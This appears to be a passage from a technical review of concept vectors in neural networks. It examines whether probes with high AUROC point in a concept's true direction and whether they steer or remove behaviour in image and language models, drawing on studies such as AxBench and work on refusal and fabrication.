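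The second test has numbers behind it. Erogullari and colleagues printed a timestamp on 40% of CelebA's blond faces and 0.5% of the others, so that VGG16 would learn to take timestamps as a sign of blond hair. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. They then tried to remove the shortcut with a method called P-ClArC, which changes each activation a to

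a′ = a − v(v·(a − m))

where v is the timestamp vector, scaled to length 1, and m is the mean activation of images without timestamps. This sets the score along v to the same value for every image.

The original pattern vector should do badly here. If 15% of the photographs show blond hair, then about 93% of those with timestamps do, compared with 10% of those without. The difference of means is then

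timestamp + 0.84 × blond hair + 0.4 × box

If these three changes are equally long and at right angles to each other, the vector is 43 degrees from the timestamp's direction. Removing the component along the vector would also remove 38% of the change that blond hair makes along its own direction, and blond hair is what the network has to recognise.

In the experiment, correction with the pattern vector made VGG16 slightly more accurate on images with timestamps and much less accurate on clean ones. With the orthogonalised vector, the network did well on both. Orthogonality alone can't explain this, because a random vector would do little harm to clean images but wouldn't remove the timestamp's effect. In the heatmaps, more of the orthogonalised vector's score also fell on the timestamp and less on the white box. The orthogonalised vector therefore probably points closer to the timestamp's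 direction.

These differences were hardly visible in AUROC. In the main experiments, the average AUROC barely changed while the vectors' directions changed a lot, so a researcher relying on it would have judged the original and orthogonalised vectors to be about equally correct. Erogullari and colleagues don't report AUROC for the vectors in these two tests, however, and the timestamp test used a stronger penalty (α = 1 and β = 100) than the main experiments.

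Damage to clean images reflects more than errors in a vector's direction, though. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet18 on two classes of FunnyBirds and taught it to predict class 1 whenever a green box appeared. They computed the box's pattern vector from pairs of images with and without the box, which is close to an ideal way of finding the edit direction. P-ClArC with this vector still cut accuracy on clean images from 98.8% to 40.1%. Ordinary birds of class 1 also scored high along the vector, so removing the box's direction pushed them towards the other class. Applying the correction only to images in which a classifier detected the box brought clean accuracy back to 97.6%.

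### The measurement that is missing

Erogullari and colleagues don't compare any of their vectors with a reference direction, but FunnyBirds would make this straightforward. One could edit the birds in pairs, as Pahde and colleagues did, and plot each vector's cosine to the edit direction beside its AUROC at every epoch. If the early rise in AUROC reflects better directions, the cosine should rise too. If the vectors are only picking up less distractor signal, the cosine should stay flat or fall.

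The orthogonalised vectors could well be more accurate than the pattern vectors here. Because of the 70% correlation, the pattern vector for a beak includes part of the change that its usual tail makes. If the four types of beak are equally common, and all types of beak and tail are equally far apart in activation space, the pattern vector for the first beak is about 31 degrees from the true direction. Pattern vectors did not have this disadvantage in the experiments with randomly placed concepts.

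Bareeva and colleagues made this comparison in ResNet18 for vectors without an orthogonality penalty. The table shows the average cosine to the change each edit made.

| Concept | Images used | Pattern | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green box, FunnyBirds | Ordinary dataset images | 0.563 | 0.042 |
| Green box, FunnyBirds | Edited pairs | 0.824 | 0.101 |
| Light reflection, skin photographs | Ordinary dataset images | 0.469 | 0.328 |
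| Light reflection, skin photographs | Edited pairs | 0.617 | 0.343 |

The gap between 0.563 and 0.824 suggests how much a pattern vector can lose when it comes from ordinary images, and so how much a correction could improve it. The paper also warns that an edited pair may not isolate the concept. For example, a green box can cover the bird's beak, so the activation changes partly because the beak is gone. Averaging over many pairs reduces this problem if the box covers different parts of different birds.

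### Do concepts have orthogonal directions?

The penalty improves the vectors only if the concepts' true directions are close to orthogonal, which is impossible for some concepts in these experiments. Every bird in FunnyBirds has exactly one of three tails. If the direction for a tail is the average change from the other two tails to that one, the three directions add up to zero in any network, and three non-zero vectors that add up to zero can't all be at right angles. When the tails are equally far apart, the directions have cosines of −0.5 with each other. Three orthogonal vectors can then have an average cosine of at most 0.82 with the true directions, which corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees. CelebA has similar cases. Adding a goatee to a clean-shaven face also changes its "No Beard" label, so the directions for the goatee and "No Beard" should overlap.

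For concepts without such logical ties, the evidence is mixed. Erogullari and colleagues argue that a layer with far more neurons than concepts has room for orthogonal directions. But a network may represent many features besides the 40 with labels, and it doesn't necessarily encode concepts orthogonally even if it has room to. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues call orthogonal encoding "arguably a strong condition". They prove that principal component analysis, which looks for orthogonal and uncorrelated directions, recovers the true concepts when those concepts are uncorrelated and orthogonally encoded. Neckties and beards are correlated, so they fail at least the first condition.

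Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied a case where the true directions are known. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia text. With 200 dimensions, words on related subjects formed clusters with overlapping directions. The overlap helps the network because the presence of "December" can contribute to reconstructing "Christmas". The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights. In a smaller test with 12 features, the directions became orthogonal once there were 12 dimensions. So the true directions of correlated concepts can overlap, and an orthogonality penalty would then wrongly remove that overlap.

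Theory doesn't settle the question either. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves an orthogonality result for concepts that are separated in a graph of dependencies, so it doesn't cover concepts that depend directly on each other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that different features can have almost parallel directions unless the lengths of the vectors involved are restricted. But *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that image models need orthogonal concepts to handle new combinations. If so, orthogonal directions are desirable, but a network that handles new combinations badly may not have them. Reports of orthogonal concepts in language models are also weaker evidence than they seem, since, as Lee and colleagues note, random concepts are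 nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces too.

Orthogonal vectors can be useful even when the true directions overlap. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that moving an activation along one of two overlapping directions also changes the other feature, and cites language models that refused fewer harmful requests when steered towards positive sentiment. An orthogonal vector may be better for changing one feature without the other, but that doesn't make it the concept's direction. Orthogonal directions also aren't necessarily independent, because non-linear layers can connect them. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore examines whether removing one direction changes how strongly later layers represent another.

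Concepts can also be separated without turning their vectors. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) keeps the original directions and describes each activation by how much of each direction it contains, plus a remainder that steering leaves alone. Suppose the directions for two concepts are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The activation (3, 1) contains two units of the first and one of the second. Adding one unit of the first gives (4, 1), which still contains one unit of the second, although its dot product with (1, 1) rises from 4 to 5. This avoids the damage in the lighting example, where both vectors were correct and only overlapped. It would not help with the original necktie and beard vectors, because adding one unit of c + 0.8b still adds 0.8 units of the beard direction.

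## Interventions: whether the model uses the direction that separates best

AUROC does not measure what later layers do with an activation, so researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing activations along it and observing the output. In these experiments, some vectors with near-perfect AUROCs steered the model well, some steered it only partly, and one increased the behaviour that the researchers wanted to reduce.

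### Adding a vector and removing it

One test adds a multiple of the vector to the activation while the model runs:

a′ = a + αv

Here v has length 1 and α is the strength. If adding a "refusal" vector makes a language model refuse, then moving the activation along that vector is sufficient for refusal, at least on the prompts tested. The other test removes whatever the activation already contains along the vector:

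a′ = a − (v·a)v

If the model then stops refusing, something along that direction was necessary for refusal.

AUROC predicts neither result. In the six photographs from the first example, the pattern vector is (1, 0) and the classifier's vector points along (1, −1). If the next layer computes g·a with weights g, adding αv to a changes the output by α(g·v). The table shows this change at α = 1 for two possible next layers.

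| Vector, scaled to length 1 | AUROC | Next layer computes neuron 1 minus neuron 2 | Next layer computes neuron 1 plus neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Classifier | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

If the next layer subtracts, the classifier's vector steers more strongly than the direction in which a necktie moves the activation, even though the two are 45 degrees apart. If the next layer adds instead, steering with the classifier's vector or removing it has no effect.

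Each test can also miss a direction that the model does use. Suppose a necktie raises two neurons from 0 to 3, and the next layer passes on the larger value. Adding 3 to either neuron has the same effect as a necktie, but removing the signal from one of them changes nothing because the other still carries it. If the next layer passes on the smaller value instead, removing the signal from one neuron is enough to block it, but adding 3 to only one neuron does nothing. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, and it helps to run both tests.

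### Controls

Adding any large enough vector changes a model's output, so researchers need to compare a concept vector's effect with that of other vectors of the same length. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) used 100 random vectors and 10 vectors made from pairs of irrelevant words. In its experiment on output format, described below, none of these had the effect of the real vector. Zero out of 100 suggests that fewer than about 3% of random vectors would have that effect, but zero out of 10 is compatible with a rate of up to 26% for vectors made from irrelevant words.

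The result also depends on the steering strength. In the same experiment, steering had no effect at strengths below 2.5 and worked on every prompt at strengths above 3.5. A researcher who had tried only a strength of 2 would have concluded that the vector had no influence. The right strength also differs between models: for a different behaviour, Galeone and colleagues needed a strength of 15 in one model and 5 in another. At excessive strengths, the first model just repeated "Paris".

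Researchers also need to check for side effects. If a test includes only questions that the model should refuse, it can't distinguish a vector that makes the model refuse those questions from one that makes it refuse everything, so the test also has to include questions that the model should answer.

### Questions about places that don't exist

Galeone and colleagues mainly studied Gemma 2-2B-it, a small language model whose activations have 2,304 numbers. They asked it 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. The model often made up answers about the invented things, but a linear probe on its activations separated the two kinds of question perfectly (AUROC 1.000) from layer 5 onwards.

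They then compared two detection vectors, meant to tell invented things from real ones, with a vector for refusal. One detection vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of question. The other comes from the model's output weights. To score each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, a language model multiplies the final activation by that token's row of output weights. Adding a token's row to the activation raises that token's score. So the researchers averaged the rows for cautious opening words like "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average of the rows for confident ones like "The" and "Paris". They made the refusal vector the same way, subtracting the average row for words like "Yes" from the average row for words like "cannot".

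Both detection vectors had an AUROC of about 1, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. The word-based detection vector had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal vector, and the mean difference had a cosine of −0.06 with it. Many directions can have the same AUROC, so low cosines between good detectors are expected.

The two detection vectors had nearly the same AUROC, but steering with them changed the model's behaviour in opposite directions. Adding the mean difference made the model refuse less and fabricate more. Adding the word-based vector at layers 20 to 25 cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40% on 100 questions about invented things, and caused no refusals on 50 questions about real things.

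Galeone and colleagues think the mean difference captured differences in prompt structure. The vector may instead have correctly represented a concept other than the one they wanted to control. The labels record whether a thing exists, but the test counts refusals. Gemma usually makes up an answer about an invented thing, so a vector that correctly represents "this thing is invented" could make it invent answers more often. A fairer test of that vector would add it to questions about real things and check whether the model starts treating them as unknown.

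The researchers also removed the detection component from the activation at the last layer. Before the removal, the model answered the Norlandia question with about 99% probability on "Nor", the start of the invented name, and its prediction barely changed afterward. But hardly anything follows the last layer except the output weights, so this result doesn't show whether earlier layers used the direction.

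Control partly worked, despite the paper's title. The researchers turned the word-based detection vector 15 degrees towards refusal and tested it on new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible inventions, while the model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. With only 30 questions of each invented kind, the 60% has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

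Turning the vector may have contributed little. In a smaller test, the model refused 12 of 20 questions about invented things without steering, 17 with the unturned detection vector, 18 with the vector turned 15 degrees, and 16 with it turned 90 degrees, which makes it almost exactly the refusal vector. These differences are too small to rank the vectors. The test on new questions did not include the unturned vector, so it can't show that turning helped.

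### A format vector that detects and steers

Gemma also provides a contrasting case. When asked for data in JSON, a structured text format, it always wrapped the data in code fences, the lines of three backticks that mark a block of code. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output weights for the backticks from those for an opening brace, which starts JSON without fences. Projecting activations onto the resulting vector separated prompts that led to fences from prompts that didn't. Adding the vector at layers 20 to 25 removed the fences in every case, and the answers, all to simple arithmetic questions, stayed correct.

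The vector both detects and controls the format largely because of how the researchers made it. Apart from a final rescaling, projecting the last layer's activation onto the vector gives the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens, which nearly determines which of them the model writes. Adding the vector raises the score of one token relative to the other. A mean-difference vector for the same behaviour was almost perpendicular to this one.

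Galeone and colleagues concluded that a high cosine between a detection vector and a control vector does not mean that the detector will steer well. The cosine between independently made vectors was near zero for both format and fabrication. Four models with similar cosines, between 0.12 and 0.20, behaved very differently. Llama 3.2-1B refused all the questions about invented things, Qwen 2.5-1.5B refused 40%, and both Gemma models mostly fabricated. Gemma 2-9B also resisted steering, although its cosine of 0.13 was almost the same as that of the smaller Gemma.

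The researchers see the small positive cosine as a regularity of language models, since it appears in all four and is the same before and after instruction tuning. But their word lists overlap. "I" is on the promoted side of both the detection and the refusal vector, "The" is on the opposing side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides of the two. If the weight rows of different tokens were orthogonal and equally long, these shared words alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. The researchers used the same lists for every model, so the similar cosines may come more from the lists than from how the models work.

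Instead of the cosine, they suggest a functional test that measures how well a vector that steers also detects. The format vector had an AUROC of about 1, and the refusal vector about 0.7. This test reverses the usual inference from AUROC, and the evidence so far comes from two behaviours.

### Empathy and wrong answers

In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) looked for an empathy direction in three language models, defining empathy as a willingness to interrupt a task to help someone. Two other models wrote 50 pairs of texts, with one text in each pair showing empathy and the other putting the task first. For each of the three models, Cadile took the difference of means from 35 pairs and tested it on the remaining 15. The AUROC at each model's best layer was 0.996 or 1.00.

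With so few test pairs, even a perfect AUROC isn't far outside the range of scores from random vectors. In one of the models, 100 random vectors had an average AUROC of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so a score of 1 is about two standard deviations above the average. Sampling error with 15 independent examples per class would explain a standard deviation of about 0.11. The rest of the spread is probably there because many random directions capture real differences between the texts, half of them with the wrong sign.

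The average success rate for steering was 61.7% in Phi-3-mini and 65.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. In Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B, a model without safety training, it was 94.4%, but this counts only attempts to add empathy. Subtracting the vector often made Dolphin produce empty replies, repeated words or fragments of code. These rates are hard to interpret because Cadile doesn't define success precisely or report a random-vector control for steering. In a scenario about suicide, the rate was 50% in both Phi-3-mini and Qwen, which is about what a useless vector would achieve if success means moving the reply in the intended direction.

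The Qwen results slightly favour AUROC, since the layers rank in the same order by AUROC and by steering success. Layer 16 had an AUROC of 1.000 and a steering success rate of 75%, layer 20 had 0.991 and 62.5%, and layer 12 had 0.964 and 58.3%. But the rates look like counts out of 24 (three scenarios at eight strengths), so they would be only 18, 15 and 14 successes.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report a more negative result in *Detection Without Correction*. They asked seven language models 500 trivia questions and computed the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers. They then added this vector at six strengths, but no wrong answers became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

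The best probes scored only between 0.58 and 0.73, so this isn't an example of a high AUROC combined with failed steering. The test is also very demanding. A model that never learned who wrote a book can't name the author however far its activation moves along a "correct answer" direction, and if steering made it answer "I don't know", that would still count as a failure. Roy and colleagues intervened only at the end of the question, one layer at a time. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the vector represents a mere correlate of wrong answers or the intervention was badly calibrated.

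The complete absence of successes is suspicious. The reported success rate was also zero when the models chose their words partly at random. Even without steering, a second random attempt should turn at least a few wrong answers into right ones, so it is hard to rule out a fault in the steering or the scoring.

### Why a good detector may not steer

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break down the effect of a small amount of steering into three factors. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability it gives to tokens associated with that concept. For refusal, these would include "cannot" and "won't". Adding v changes this probability by approximately

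σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

J is a matrix of slopes that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the token scores, so Jv is the list of score changes that v produces. The list r has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

AUROC measures none of these factors. The first, capacity, is large if the vector changes the scores of likely tokens by different amounts, since raising all scores equally would leave the probabilities unchanged. The second, responsiveness, equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the concept's current probability. It is 0.5 when q is one half and about 0.1 when q is 1%, so steering has less effect where the concept is unlikely. The third, alignment, measures whether the vector favours the concept's tokens over others. If it is negative,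 adding the vector makes the concept less likely.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the other two factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect. In each model, sensitivity to changes was concentrated in roughly 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions. A classifier can separate its training examples using any of the thousands of dimensions, including many that hardly affect the output.

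This is one way for a model to encode a concept without using it. A 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, which Shafran and Geva cite, reached a similar conclusion from the model's behaviour. It found that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the information matters to that behaviour.

Random vectors are also a lenient control. The output is sensitive to few directions, so most of a random vector lies in dimensions that have little effect on it. In these experiments, mean-difference vectors had 90.4% more capacity than random vectors of the same length, so they would change the output more even if they pointed towards the wrong concept. A vector for an unrelated concept with a similar overall effect on the output is a stricter control.

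The position at which the vector is added also matters. In one example, the prompt stated that box A was blue and box B was green, and asked for the colour of box A. The researchers estimated that adding a "green" vector at the earlier word "green" would affect the probability of the answer "green" 3.2 times as much as adding it at the end of the prompt. This might help explain failures like that of Roy and colleagues, who steered at a single position.

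The most useful direction for a concept also changed with the context. For most models, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts had cosines below 0.2. Low cosines alone are weak evidence, because very different vectors can have similar effects, and the formula for the best direction divides by the model's sensitivity, much as Fisher's vector divides by the noise. So Shafran and Geva also tested directions from one context in another. These had at most about 40% of the alignment of the best direction for that context, and less than 10% in early layers. If "correct" refers to how the model uses a concept, there may be no fixed vector that is correct in every context.

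### Probes restricted to influential directions

Shafran and Geva used these results to build better steering vectors. They found the 128 directions with the largest average effect on the output, and trained a linear probe that could use only those. This restriction lowered the median accuracy at detecting concepts from 93.8% to 90.4%. To measure steering, they had a language model rate how strongly the generated text expressed the concept and how fluent it was, and combined the two ratings. The restricted probes raised the median combined score by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma.

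Under the earlier Gaussian assumptions, these accuracies would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.985 and 0.97. A researcher who chose between the two probes by AUROC would then pick the one that steers worse.

However, the plain difference of means often steered the model about as well as the restricted probe, and it needs neither training nor a calculation of the model's sensitivity. The restricted probe's improvement may therefore come partly from undoing a disadvantage of classifiers, since the directions they use to cancel noise may have little effect on the output.

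The probe still recognised most concepts, with only a small loss in accuracy, when it was restricted to about 3% of the dimensions. We can therefore choose a vector for its effect on the model and keep most of its ability to detect the concept, but standard training doesn't do this automatically.

### When the probe marks its own work

A steering experiment needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on the vector under test. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, trained linear probes for concepts such as sarcasm and positive sentiment, and used the probes' weights as steering vectors. They chose each strength so that the probe would assign the concept a probability of about 0.9999. If w contains the probe's weights and b is its constant, the required strength is

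α = (t − w·a − b) / ‖w‖

where t is the target expressed as log-odds, here about 9.2. Adding αw/‖w‖ to the activation increases the probe's output by exactly the missing amount.

One measure of success was whether the probe reached its target. The rate was 1.000 for every dataset, for both adding and removing the concept. The formula guarantees this for any nonzero weights, so a random vector scored with its own probe would also reach 1.000. The result confirms that the calculation worked, but it is not evidence about the model's behaviour.

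Gao and colleagues recognise that this measure doesn't guarantee good results in the generated text. For sentiment, they also had a language model rate film reviews that weren't labelled with the method that produced them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average strength of the target sentiment was 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with vectors from a rival method and 2.88 with theirs. Only 160 of the 300 cases gave valid text under every condition. The vectors had an effect, but a modest one compared with the probe's perfect score.

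In one of their examples, steering towards hate speech turned a sentence about social media into one that praises diverse perspectives and an inclusive society. This would count as a success by the probe's measure, which shows how far the two measures can differ. A single example can't show how often this happens.

### Problems with deletion

Removing a concept seems to be a more direct test of whether a model needs it. Many measures of faithfulness work by deleting the concepts that an explanation identifies as important and checking how much the model's performance drops. Kumar and Ahuja raise two objections to such tests, imperfect deletion and unrealistic activations, which they take from earlier research into explanations based on parts of the input.

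Both problems occur in the six photographs, even with the correct direction. Photograph A has the activation (6, 4). A necktie adds 2 to neuron 1, so without the necktie the activation would be (4, 4). If the next layer computes neuron 1 minus neuron 2, removing the necktie should lower its output from 2 to 0.

| Change to photograph A | Activation | Output of the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 4) | 2 |
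| Edit out the necktie | (4, 4) | 0 |
| Set neuron 1 to zero | (0, 4) | −4 |
| Set neuron 1 to its mean without neckties | (2, 4) | −2 |

None of the six photographs produces a negative output. Deletion removes the effect of lighting on neuron 1 but leaves it on neuron 2, a combination that no photograph in the set has. A researcher would see a drop of 4 or 6, of which the necktie accounts for only 2. This exaggerates the necktie's importance, even though (1, 0) is exactly the direction in which a necktie changes the activation. Bareeva and colleagues' correction for the green box had a similar problem when it reduced accuracy on clean images.

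Adding a vector can also produce unrealistic activations, so researchers test several strengths and check whether the text stays fluent. In Shafran and Geva's experiments, interventions that kept the text fluent mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already likely.

Instead of intervening on activations, Kumar and Ahuja prefer to reproduce the outputs from concept scores. They also require a measure of faithfulness to give worse results when they randomise the explanation. One existing measure still gave perfect scores after they randomised the importance of every concept. But their own measure works only at the final layer, where the output is a weighted sum, so it can't replace interventions at earlier layers, where most concept vectors come from.

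A gentler intervention is to swap in activations from another run. Galeone and colleagues replaced the late-layer activations of a run that would have produced code fences with those from a run that produced clean JSON. The fences disappeared in all ten trials. The replacement activations were realistic because they came from the model itself, but swapping the whole activation doesn't test any particular direction.

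A researcher could test a single direction by taking two images that differ only in the concept and replacing only the component of one activation along that direction with the other's. For photograph A and its necktie-free version, this gives (4, 4) along (1, 0) and (5, 5) along the classifier's vector. The next layer's output is 0 in both cases, as it should be. So even a well-designed intervention, judged by the output, can't show which of the two vectors is the direction in which a necktie changes the activation.

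## Comparisons across many concepts and metrics

Most of the steering experiments described so far covered only a few behaviours, so their results might not hold for other concepts. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared nine methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It measured how well each method detects concepts, using AUROC, and how well it steers. The ranking of the methods by detection agrees only weakly with their ranking by steering.

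### How AxBench produces its scores

AxBench takes its concepts from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few vectors in a dictionary of thousands. Each of these vectors is called a feature, and a language model has written a short description of what seems to activate it. AxBench uses these descriptions as its concepts, such as "terms related to root in mathematical contexts".

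GPT-4o-mini then writes the positive examples by answering random instructions and working the concept into its answers. The ordinary negatives are Gemma's answers to other instructions. Each concept has 144 training texts, half of which contain the concept. The test set also includes a few hard negatives. To make these, GPT-4o-mini lists words related to the concept, finds an unrelated second meaning for one of them, and writes an answer that uses the word in that sense. If the concept is mathematical roots, the answer might be about tree roots.

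This procedure makes authorship correlate with the concept, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept but not the ordinary negatives. A test set has about 76 texts. If 36 have the concept and 36 are ordinary negatives, the other four are hard negatives, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote. A vector that detected only the author would rank 90% of the positive-negative pairs correctly and tie on the rest, for an AUROC of 0.95, which is higher than any method's average. Genre can also correlate with the concept. All the positive examples for a programming concept answer coding instructions, compared with 15% of the ordinary negatives, so a vector that detected only code would score 0.925 against those negatives.

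A classifier that only counts words, with no access to Gemma's activations, had an average AUROC of 0.914. Wu and colleagues say it exploits statistical biases in machine-written text, though nobody has shown that the vectors rely on these cues.

For steering, they add each vector to Gemma's activations while it answers ten everyday instructions, at 14 different strengths. GPT-4o-mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), how closely it relates to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

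score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. Five of the instructions determine the best strength for each concept, and the other five provide the reported score.

### Nine methods and two rankings

The table averages the scores over both layers of both models.

| Method | AUROC | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
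| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Wu and colleagues train the ReFT-r1 vector for detection and steering together. They train the supervised steering vector only to make Gemma more likely to produce the example texts. Linear artificial tomography uses the main direction of the differences between random pairs of activations. The principal component is the main direction of variation among activations with the concept. SAE-A is a variant of the SAE method, described below. Prompting doesn't use a vector. It detects the concept by having a language model rate whether it is present, and steers with a written instruction.

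The difference of means, the probe and ReFT-r1 have statistically indistinguishable AUROCs, but ReFT-r1's steering score is more than five times the probe's. A researcher choosing among these three by AUROC would have no reason to prefer ReFT-r1, even though it steers best.

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well the two orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. If D is the difference between a method's two ranks, the squared differences here add up to 80, so

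ρ = 1 − 6ΣD² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 80)/720 = 0.33

With nine methods, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.4 to 0.8, and two random rankings would agree at least this well about one time in five. The interval also assumes the methods are a random sample, which they aren't. Leaving out prompting lowers the correlation to 0.29. The correlation ranges from 0.18 to 0.58 when computed separately for the four combinations of model and layer.

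The probe and the supervised steering vector account for most of the disagreement. Without them, the correlation across the other seven methods is 0.75. This is weak evidence, because the two methods were dropped after the results were known, but the probe's poor steering fits the earlier finding that classifiers use directions that have little effect on the output. The supervised steering vector's result is harder to explain, because that vector was trained to steer.

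The test may have put this vector at a disadvantage. AxBench multiplies each strength by the largest projection onto the vector in the detection data. The other vectors have length 1, but this one doesn't, so its length counts twice in the size of the change. The best strength may therefore have been outside the range that Wu and colleagues tried. They also chose the training settings for the probe, ReFT-r1 and the supervised steering vector by AUROC on ten concepts, and the settings that detect best may not steer best.

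The ranking of the steering scores also isn't settled. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the AxBench ratings but chooses a strength for each pair of feature and label, and it argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Moving SAE features just above the difference of means in the table would lower the rank correlation from 0.33 to 0.22. *MAxBench* (2026) adds a fourth rating to the score, for how much of a concept's range the steered texts cover.

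### Selecting features by AUROC

SAE-A is a more direct test of AUROC as a proxy. The plain SAE method uses the feature whose description defines the concept. SAE-A instead computes the AUROC of every feature on the training texts and selects the highest-scoring one.

Selection raised the average AUROC on the test texts from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Steering got slightly worse in three of the four combinations of model and layer and slightly better in the fourth. In concept-by-concept comparisons with the original feature, the selected feature had a win rate of 48.8%, counting each tie as half a win. Wu and colleagues conclude that "better classification does not directly lead to better steering".

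An SAE has separate vectors for reading and writing each feature, and AxBench detects with the first and steers with the second. SAE-A therefore shows that a reading vector's AUROC poorly predicts how well its writing vector steers. Both methods also steer badly, so neither could do much worse than the other. But steering could have improved a lot, and it did not improve despite a large gain in AUROC.

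Another experiment in AxBench uses the same vector for both tasks. Wu and colleagues trained a network to predict a ReFT-r1 vector from a concept's description, and a linear map to translate vectors between the two models. They tested the network and the map on concepts not used in this training. The table compares the results with those of vectors trained in the usual way.

| Source of the ReFT-r1 vector | AUROC, 2B | Steering, 2B | AUROC, 9B | Steering, 9B |
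|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the concept's texts | 0.965 | 0.509 | 0.966 | 0.630 |
| Predicted from the description | 0.945 | 0.415 | 0.965 | 0.466 |
| Translated from the other model | 0.954 | 0.444 | 0.974 | 0.541 |

AUROC changed by at most 0.02, while steering scores fell by 13 to 26%. For the vectors translated into the 9B model, AUROC rose slightly although their steering scores fell. The predicted and translated vectors probably differ from the originals in directions that affect the output more than the ranking.

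AUROC can also supply the vector's entries. A method called AurA computes the AUROC of each neuron separately and gives neuron j the weight

v_j = max(0, 2(AUROC_j − 0.5))

In the lighting example, neuron 2 has an AUROC of 0.5 and gets no weight, so AurA finds the necktie's direction exactly. Choosing the whole vector by AUROC would give Fisher's vector, which is 39 degrees away. Scoring neurons one at a time avoids the tilt caused by correlated noise, but other errors remain. In the earlier example where the concept's direction is (10, 1) because one neuron has a larger scale, both neurons have the same AUROC, so AurA gives (1, 1), which is 39 degrees off. AurA also ignores any neuron whose activation the concept lowers.

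Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, compare AurA and many other methods on image networks. They measure AUROC, remove each concept by deleting the activation's component along its vector, and check whether accuracy falls on images that never had the concept. The support vector machine separated concepts best and its vectors overlapped least, but removing concepts with it still harmed accuracy on those images, often more than using SAE-based vectors did. *SwordBench* calls standard classification metrics "insufficient proxies" for this damage. But the green-box experiment showed that removing even a nearly ideal direction can harm clean images, so the damage doesn't measure the vector's angle.

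### Evidence that detection and steering go together

Some results do suggest that AUROC and steering performance are related. In AxBench, the three methods with AUROCs below 0.8 all steer poorly. When Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 on between 6 and 144 examples, detection and steering scores both rose with more data in the earlier layers, although the trend in detection was less clear in the larger model. A vector trained on too few examples is noisy, and reducing the noise can improve both detection and steering.

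Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, report that steering results mirror the ranking of methods on detection. Their method, HARP, gives a language model tools for searching and combining activations. To detect a concept, the model writes 25 minimal-pair sentences and takes a difference of means. They compared HARP with SAE features and an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations) on ten AxBench concepts at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

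| Method | AUROC, all negatives | AUROC, hard negatives only | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.20 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 | – |
| SAE feature | 0.704 | 0.693 | 0.02 |

The oracle doesn't produce a vector, so the comparison with steering covers only two methods. Two unrelated rankings of two methods would agree half the time. The tested strengths ran from 0.4 to 60 for the SAE and from 10 to 800 for HARP, because their vectors work on different scales. Only one of the ten SAE features had a non-zero steering score at any strength, so the SAE's average comes entirely from that concept. The result is compatible with AUROC predicting steering but adds little to the evidence from AxBench.

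The hard-negative scores are more informative. There were only 48 hard negatives, about 12% of all negatives, so they barely affect the first column. HARP and the oracle seem to have done almost equally well on ordinary negatives, with AUROCs of about 0.90 and 0.89, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from the hard negatives. Balasubramanian and Feizi think the oracle relies partly on surface cues.

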